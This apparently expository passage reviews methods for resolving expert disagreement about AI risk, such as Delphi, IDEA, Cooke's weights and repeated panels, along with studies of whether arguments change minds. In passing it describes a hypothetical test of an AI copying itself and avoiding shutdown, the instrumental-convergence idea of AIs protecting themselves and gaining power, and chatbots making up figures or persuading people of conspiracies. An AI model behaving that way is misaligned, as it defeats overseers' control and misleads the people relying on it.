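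The method doesn't always change minds. A large collaboration on two theories of consciousness, published in 2025, tested predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. Some of each theory's predictions failed, and neither camp gave up its theory. Many attempts are never finished. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *there should be a public adversarial collaboration on ai x* noted that many teams had dropped out of the adversarial collaboration contest that the blog Slate Star Codex ran in 2019.

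The psychologists who succeeded could collect or reanalyze their data within a few years, and their disputes were narrow enough for one experiment to matter. The participants in the AI project disagreed about the year 2100, and nearly all of their cruxes were at least six years away. Narrower disputes about present-day AI are better suited to the method, because researchers can rerun a test under conditions both sides approve.

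One of the moderators sketched such a test during the project. Someone would ask an AI system to do something harmless, such as make a dinner reservation, and see whether it tried on its own to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake, who already accepted that such behavior was plausible, thought the result would be only somewhat useful and that a limited incident might even lower the risk by alarming people in time. Real physical harm would move Blake's forecast slightly, and harm that continued or grew would move it further.

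## Structured expert elicitation and repeated panels

A government or company that has to set a policy on AI may need a probability even when experts can't agree on one. Regulators in other fields often get theirs through *structured expert elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Any such procedure has to handle disagreement, which can be done by asking experts to reconsider, averaging their answers, or giving more weight to those who have been accurate before.

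### The Delphi method, IDEA and Cooke's weights

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with it in 1963. It runs in rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organizers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and can change their estimates.
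4. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop moving, the organizers report the average or the median.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague. But an expert may revise an estimate because someone else's reasons are good, or only because being far from the group is uncomfortable, and the final figures look the same either way.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi process. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts first study the evidence and make private estimates. They then discuss the points on which they differ most and make a second private estimate, and the organizers combine the results. The experts don't have to agree or change their answers. To reduce overconfidence, the organizers ask for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible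 value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

Delphi and IDEA studies usually count every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests the experts first, using *seed questions* whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high figures that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If those percentages are right, then on average, out of 20 questions, one true value will fall below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure.

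The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. For N questions, let *p* be the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals and *s* the actual share. The organizers calculate

**2 × N × the sum of s × ln(s / p)**

and look up how often chance alone would produce a figure at least this large (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the score. The table assumes that the misses fall equally at both ends.

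| True values outside the expert's range, out of 20 | Calibration score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ones. If two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the one with four misses gets about 100 times the weight of the one with eight. One or two experts can therefore determine almost the whole result.

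Researchers can test Cooke's weights on questions whose answers they know. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combined the answers of several language models and found that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. The advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

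Nobody can run this check for an AI catastrophe, and suitable seed questions are hard to find. Questions about AI benchmarks are the obvious candidates, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to views on long-run risk. The answers also tend to move together, because faster-than-expected progress makes every cautious benchmark forecast wrong at once. Twenty such questions may contain little more information than a handful of independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem.

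The method used to combine experts' estimates can affect the result more than their discussion does. If three experts put a risk at 0.1, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 5 percent and the average is about 15 percent. Cooke's method could give almost anything from 0.1 to 40 percent, depending on which experts did well on the seed questions.

### Two groups that talked themselves apart

A small pilot study shows the effect of discussion when there is no time for news to influence the estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop on AI and cybercrime. They asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware for an attack on a large company with a language model's help.

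The organizers told the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25 percent, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, from the easiest to the hardest. For each, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Two groups of experts did this in parallel.

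Seven experts produced 29 pairs of first and second estimates. In ten pairs the estimate didn't change, and the median change was one percentage point. The largest change, from 75 to 30 percent, was on the easiest puzzle, where everyone else had started between 25 and 35. The first estimate probably came from a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up, and clearing up misunderstandings is one of the purposes of the IDEA protocol.

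The table shows each group's average before and after discussion, calculated from the individual estimates.

| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 2 hours | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 4 hours | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 5.5 hours | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

On the four-hour puzzle, group A's estimates ranged from 40 to 60 percent before discussion and from 55 to 60 percent afterwards. Both remaining members of group B ended at 33 percent. Members of each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the organizers had run only one group, its members' agreement would have looked like progress towards the truth. The result shows that this can happen, but five people are too few to show how often it does.

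The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard technical problems. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated challenges, while real malware involves many messy, connected ones. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. People disagree in the same way about METR's time horizons, which are also measured on self-contained tasks.

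The workshop's design also set a default. The 25 percent baseline gave everyone the same starting point, and most first estimates for the easiest puzzle were within five percentage points of it. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

In a longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion between them. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because the lone dissenter may be right. Cooke's seed questions are meant to show whether the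 dissenter's narrow ranges have contained the true answer before.

The same researchers had language models play the experts. The models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. A second round made no significant difference to the quality of the models' estimates, so the researchers dropped it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models for the whole panel and the mediator. Researchers can repeat an elicitation with only the evidence or the wording changed, which is hard with people because they remember their earlier answers. This isolates the effect of the procedure on language models, but not on people.

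### What a question takes for granted

A much larger Delphi study shows how the wording of a question can determine what counts as normal. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated up to 24 risks by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

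The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
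| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but put only five above 10 percent with mitigations. Anyone who quotes the figure of 18 assumes that nobody will do more to reduce the risks. Neither that assumption nor the assumption that everybody will make a sensible effort is a neutral default. An unconditional forecast would also need a probability for each scenario.

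The threshold for a catastrophe matters even more. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those forecasters were considering something like 800 million deaths. The Delphi study originally set its financial threshold at $10 billion. The organizers raised it to $100 billion after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even at the higher threshold, a very bad wave of cybercrime could count. The study's figures are also averages, which a few high estimates can pull up. Experts rated only the risks they specialized in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

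In the second and third rounds, the survey form also defaulted to each expert's previous answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so a stable answer doesn't necessarily mean that the expert weighed and rejected the other experts' reasons. A changed answer could reflect those reasons or two months of AI news.

By the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve them. The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters gives little reason to expect that it would.

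The best-known wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The group asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

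An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. In the group's 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The 69-year difference between the two questions is much larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

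One likely reason is that the occupations question first asked people about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and had them name one that would be among the last to be automated, so they answered with a hard-to-automate job in mind. A person thinking about a whole job may presume that humans will keep doing it until someone shows otherwise, while a person thinking about tasks may picture machines taking them over one at a time. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as what AI researchers expect has adopted one of those presumptions, probably without realizing it.

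### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys drew a new sample each time, so a change in the forecast dates could come from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in 2025 that surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were especially engaged, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

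Panelists answer a new set of questions, called a wave, each month. They give either probabilities or estimates of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first waves, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts all agreed on a central forecast.

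The panel's white paper at first reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" and "moderate" as the best description of what had happened.

Those questions have different answers. Suppose an expert really does think that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. The expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it even if it isn't. The expected share is then:

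**0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = about 36%**

The best answer is 36 percent under the institute's scoring rule, which penalizes squared error, but it would be 20 percent under a rule that penalizes absolute error. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question, and presumably others did too, so it is unclear exactly what the 23 percent represents.

The institute corrected the report but defended asking about a future vote. It argued that it could score the forecasts by counting votes, even if people still disagreed in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a decent reason to ask the question, but titotal is right that the survey should also have asked the experts directly what they believe.

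The commenter who first spotted the mistake was more concerned about the "slow" scenario, which included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. The commenter thought AI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that far by the end of 2030. That is an extreme view, but someone who holds it still has to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Other people can also infer from the lowest option what the organizers regard as slow, which moves the burden of proof onto those who expect less progress.

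### The first repeated question

The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists again estimated how important AI will be by 2040, spreading their probability across the levels of a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The table shows the average expected level among panelists who answered both times.

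| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters and experts revised their forecasts in the same direction, but superforecasters moved almost twice as far, which cut the gap between the two groups by more than half. In the 2022 tournament, the gap had narrowed only because the experts moved toward the superforecasters. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so they ended up further from the experts' forecasts.

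Respondents' choices of the most likely level also shifted. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" (38 percent) to "technology of the century" (43 percent). Experts now give Level 9 a 24 percent chance and Level 10 an 11 percent chance.

Discussion probably didn't cause the change, because the panelists fill in a survey without debating, though they can read the results the institute publishes after each wave. Dropouts can't explain the change, since the comparison covers only people who answered twice.

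Some of the movement is noise, because people rarely give the same answer nine months apart. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15 percent (about 40) rose by more than one level and 11 percent (about 29) fell by more than one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time. The evidence for a real shift comes from the many smaller changes, more of which were upward than downward.

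Events are therefore the best explanation for the average rise. The institute's summary doesn't give the panelists' reasons for changing their answers, but they may have been reacting to AI's progress on software tasks. During the survey, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, as METR measures it, doubled from 1.5 hours to just over three. In the following wave, some panelists cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict it.

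Nobody can say yet whether the panelists' forecasts became more accurate, because the question concerns 2040. A shift of 0.2 or 0.4 on a ten-level scale is modest for nine months in which AI improved so quickly. The small average change could mean that the experts already expected rapid progress and so had no reason to change their forecasts, or that they were slow to react.

The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

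The experts gave advanced AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance for 2050 is therefore 40 percent. On the same condition, they gave a 75 percent chance of arrival by 2065, which puts even odds overall at around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance by 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047 if it arrives by then. In 2022, they had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, though the definition was different then.

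Summaries of such surveys can lead to this sort of misreading. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the forecasting company Good Judgment complained that the institute's short summary of Wave 5, on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, gave a very different impression from the full report.

### Forecasts that have come due

A panel that meets every month also makes many short-term forecasts, which show whether its members are keeping up with AI progress. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed.

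The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of these, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by less than the percentages suggest.

Two later forecasts were probably also too low. In spring 2026 the median expert expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey had closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

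Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from another survey with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics. They were fairly close on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. The only large error was on Cybench, the benchmark in the malware workshop, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

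Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and suggested two causes of the Cybench error. Some respondents called the benchmark hard and didn't extend the existing trend, in effect presuming that a hard test stays unsolved. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, a mistake that better knowledge of AI's abilities wouldn't have corrected.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

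Panelists who predicted AI's abilities perfectly could still disagree about the consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the disagreement about the US economy comes from different predictions of AI's abilities and how much from different views of what those abilities would do to the economy. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

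For example, suppose an economist named Anna gives rapid AI progress a 30 percent chance, and another named Ben gives it 50 percent. Both expect the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without rapid progress. If it happens, Anna expects 3 percent growth a year and Ben expects 8 percent.

| | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own views | 2.3% | 5% | 2.7 points |
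| Anna accepts Ben's view of AI progress | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Anna accepts Ben's view of its effects | 3.8% | 5% | 1.2 points |

Persuading Anna that rapid progress is more likely would hardly narrow the gap, because she doesn't think such progress would change the economy much. Karger and colleagues applied a more general version of this calculation, called a variance decomposition, to the experts' forecasts and found the same pattern. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

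In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. The five groups therefore presume that AI will raise growth modestly, and anyone who predicts explosive growth has to overcome that presumption. A more impressive model won't be enough, because most respondents already expect impressive models. The argument has to address what would stop or slow the economic effects, such as work that still needs people or firms that are slow to adopt new tools.

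The groups' policy preferences differed more than their forecasts. Experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those measures but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

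| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By Bayes' rule, going from 2 to 10 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. That is a much bigger shift than four months of argument produced in the 2022 tournament. But these figures are only predictions of how the experts would think, and people in the adversarial collaboration weren't good at predicting that. The figures don't contradict the economists' result, because each person's forecast can depend heavily on how fast AI advances even if most of the disagreement between people is about something else.

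Which group seems most worried also depends on the size of the disaster. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a 70 percent chance, more than the median expert's 62 percent and twice the public's 35 percent. The superforecasters who seemed unconcerned in 2022 were answering questions about extinction and the deaths of hundreds of millions.

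Optimists and pessimists in the ninth wave agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

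## Experiments and audience votes on whether arguments change minds

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed the skeptical forecasters' views in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but they already knew a good deal about the subject. Many other people have barely heard the arguments about AI risk. Several researchers have measured how hearing them affects people's opinions, usually by asking for those opinions before and after presenting the case that AI is dangerous.

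### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at Harvard University. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, reports how the audience's opinions changed.

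The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 answered both before and after. The median rose by one range, the smallest increase possible, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent (midpoints of 50 and 70 percent). The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent because most people gave the same answer twice.

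| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts lowered their estimates, so the fall among experts may mean nothing. The fact that none of the ten raised theirs is more informative. If experts had been as likely to raise their estimates as everyone else, the chance that none would was about 1 percent. If they had been as likely to do so as the people who had heard a great deal, the chance was about 8 percent.

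Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This ratio compares the observed split, in which 29 people raised their answers and 6 lowered them, with an even split. It is strong evidence that the audience's answers rose, but not that the rise was large or that AI is dangerous. The average answer changed as much as it would under Bayes' rule given evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

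The study had no comparison group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice, so it couldn't measure how much estimates change without any argument about AI. Even that group wouldn't have shown how much of the rise came from a wish to agree with the speaker. Testing that would take an audience that heard an equally confident speaker argue the opposite. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares didn't survey anyone again later, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

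Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this supports the view that people really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people tend to feel surer after hearing a persuasive case for something false, so the rise in confidence doesn't show that the newcomers' judgment improved.

### What happens with a comparison

In a casual poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person estimated the probability of disaster from advanced AI, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. About 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 points.

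One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Much of the change in estimates in this poll therefore seems to have been noise or a response to the format.

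*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger randomized experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, those who had read the headlines rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher. Because participants were assigned at random, the headlines must have caused most of that difference. The paper reports no follow-up. A few headlines contain little argument, so this looks more like persuasion than better judgment, although a reader who learns for the first time that scientists are worried has learned something relevant.

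In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, while the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. The safety-testing result is hard to interpret because the surveys before and after the reading asked different questions about it, and the second set may have drawn more negative answers regardless of the articles. More than 700 other participants read neutral articles and answered the same questions. Comparing the two groups would have settled this, but Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

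Even a lasting change in belief might not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most.

### Machine learning researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates's invitations said the interviews would be about the future of the field and didn't mention AI safety, so the researchers were less self-selected than people who go to an author's talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have a reason to avoid being shut off.

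Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that the researchers were split on whether each argument was valid. Of the 30 who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might, including two who put it within 50 years. Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share of all 97 would be 25 percent.

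Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates notes that none of that 15 percent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. People who said at the time that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect.

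Few studies of AI risk follow people for this long, and the replies came before ChatGPT, so its release can't explain them. But Gates asked only a yes-or-no question. Someone who left the interview more convinced that the worries were silly could also have said yes, so the answers don't show which way anyone's views changed or by how much. A second group, interviewed for an hour about AI's benefits, would have shown how many researchers report a lasting effect after any long conversation about their field.

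Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a much smaller intervention with proper randomization. The study surveyed 111 AI experts and assigned each a reading that took less than five minutes. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

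The ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. One participant used the same stock-market comparison as adgeo's friends to dismiss a reading that extrapolated from a graph.

### The Munk Debate vote

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, poll the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins. The motion on June 22, 2023, was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

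Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent supported the motion, which it records as a 3 percent swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

Munk Debates (2023) stated in a notice six days later that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 percent is the net change, not the share of people who switched. It would be the same if 20 percent of the audience had switched towards the motion and 23 percent away from it.

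It is also possible that nobody switched sides. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) says the voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. They first reported 61 percent support for the motion and later corrected the figure to 64. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had replied. If 70 percent of the motion's supporters and 80 percent of its opponents had answered the email, support would have come out at 64 percent with nobody changing their mind.

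Even with a working voting system, audience members would have had an incentive to misreport their starting view. Since the swing decides the winner, an opponent of the motion can help their own side by voting for it at first and against it afterwards. In an audience of 1,000, 30 such people could produce this result. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the organizers couldn't have detected it. LeCun and Mitchell also had more people to win over, because two-thirds of the audience began on the other side.

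A yes-or-no vote also misses many changes of belief. Someone whose estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 30 percent to 10 percent could reasonably vote for the motion both times, since a 10 percent chance is still a threat. People who buy tickets to a debate about AI also aren't a representative sample of the public, so even a large swing in honest votes would be weak evidence of how other people would respond.

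### Conversations with a language model

No published randomized trial seems to have had people discuss extinction from AI with a language model. Someone has built a chatbot to argue that the risk is real. In a forum thread about it, *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a participant conceded that the chatbot had made up a figure about expert opinion, though one close to the real survey results.

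The closest evidence comes from research on belief in conspiracy theories. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes a study of 2,190 Americans in which a tailored conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why this works and found that the effect persisted when the researchers roughly halved the length of the chatbot's replies or warned people that it would try to persuade them. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the chatbot not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

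People responded to facts, which looks like good judgment, but they can't always tell whether the apparent evidence they respond to is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Afterwards, the researchers had to tell participants that they had probably heard false claims and arrange a second conversation to correct them.

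Studies of AI risk can't check whether an argument moved people towards the truth, as studies of conspiracy theories can, because nobody knows which forecast of extinction is right. They need another standard for good judgment, and Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest using deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. If a chatbot shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that the chatbot helps people think.

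The experiment involved 4,088 people and 65 policy proposals, 34 of them about how AI chatbots should behave and none about extinction. Three-quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed proposals with one of six language models. The rest chatted with a model about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot can't explain the result.

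Opinions moved closer together in the deliberative polls but spread slightly further apart after the conversations with language models, though not reliably more than in the travel group. This may be because someone alone with a chatbot never has to answer a person who disagrees. A deliberative poll on extinction risk would give researchers a standard for judging events like Soares's talk.

### Why newcomers move and experts don't

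A simple Bayesian explanation is that an argument counts as evidence only once. If the case for danger has a likelihood ratio of 3, a newcomer who starts at 50 percent should go to 75 percent on hearing it. An expert who took it into account years ago should not change their estimate, however good the argument is. A commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because the commenter already knew and accepted all the points LeCun and Mitchell made.

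The Harvard results don't quite fit this explanation. If the experts had already taken into account the arguments that moved the newcomers, their estimates should have been higher from the start. But Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between people's familiarity with the subject and their starting estimates. After the event, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more.

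The Bayesian explanation could still hold if the experts had also counted the replies to those arguments. Newcomers who kept reading would then come back down, and part of their 12-point rise would have been an overreaction to one evening. The AI Impacts poll fits this, since adding counterarguments reversed the direction in which most people moved. Self-selection could also have hidden a real difference at the start, because a newcomer who spends an evening hearing about extinction is probably more worried than most.

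People's area of expertise also matters. The ten at Harvard considered themselves experts on the arguments about AI risk. Field's participants were mostly experts in machine learning, and 63 percent had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain power. People who barely know an argument can't have already taken it fully into account, yet Field's experts hardly changed their views.

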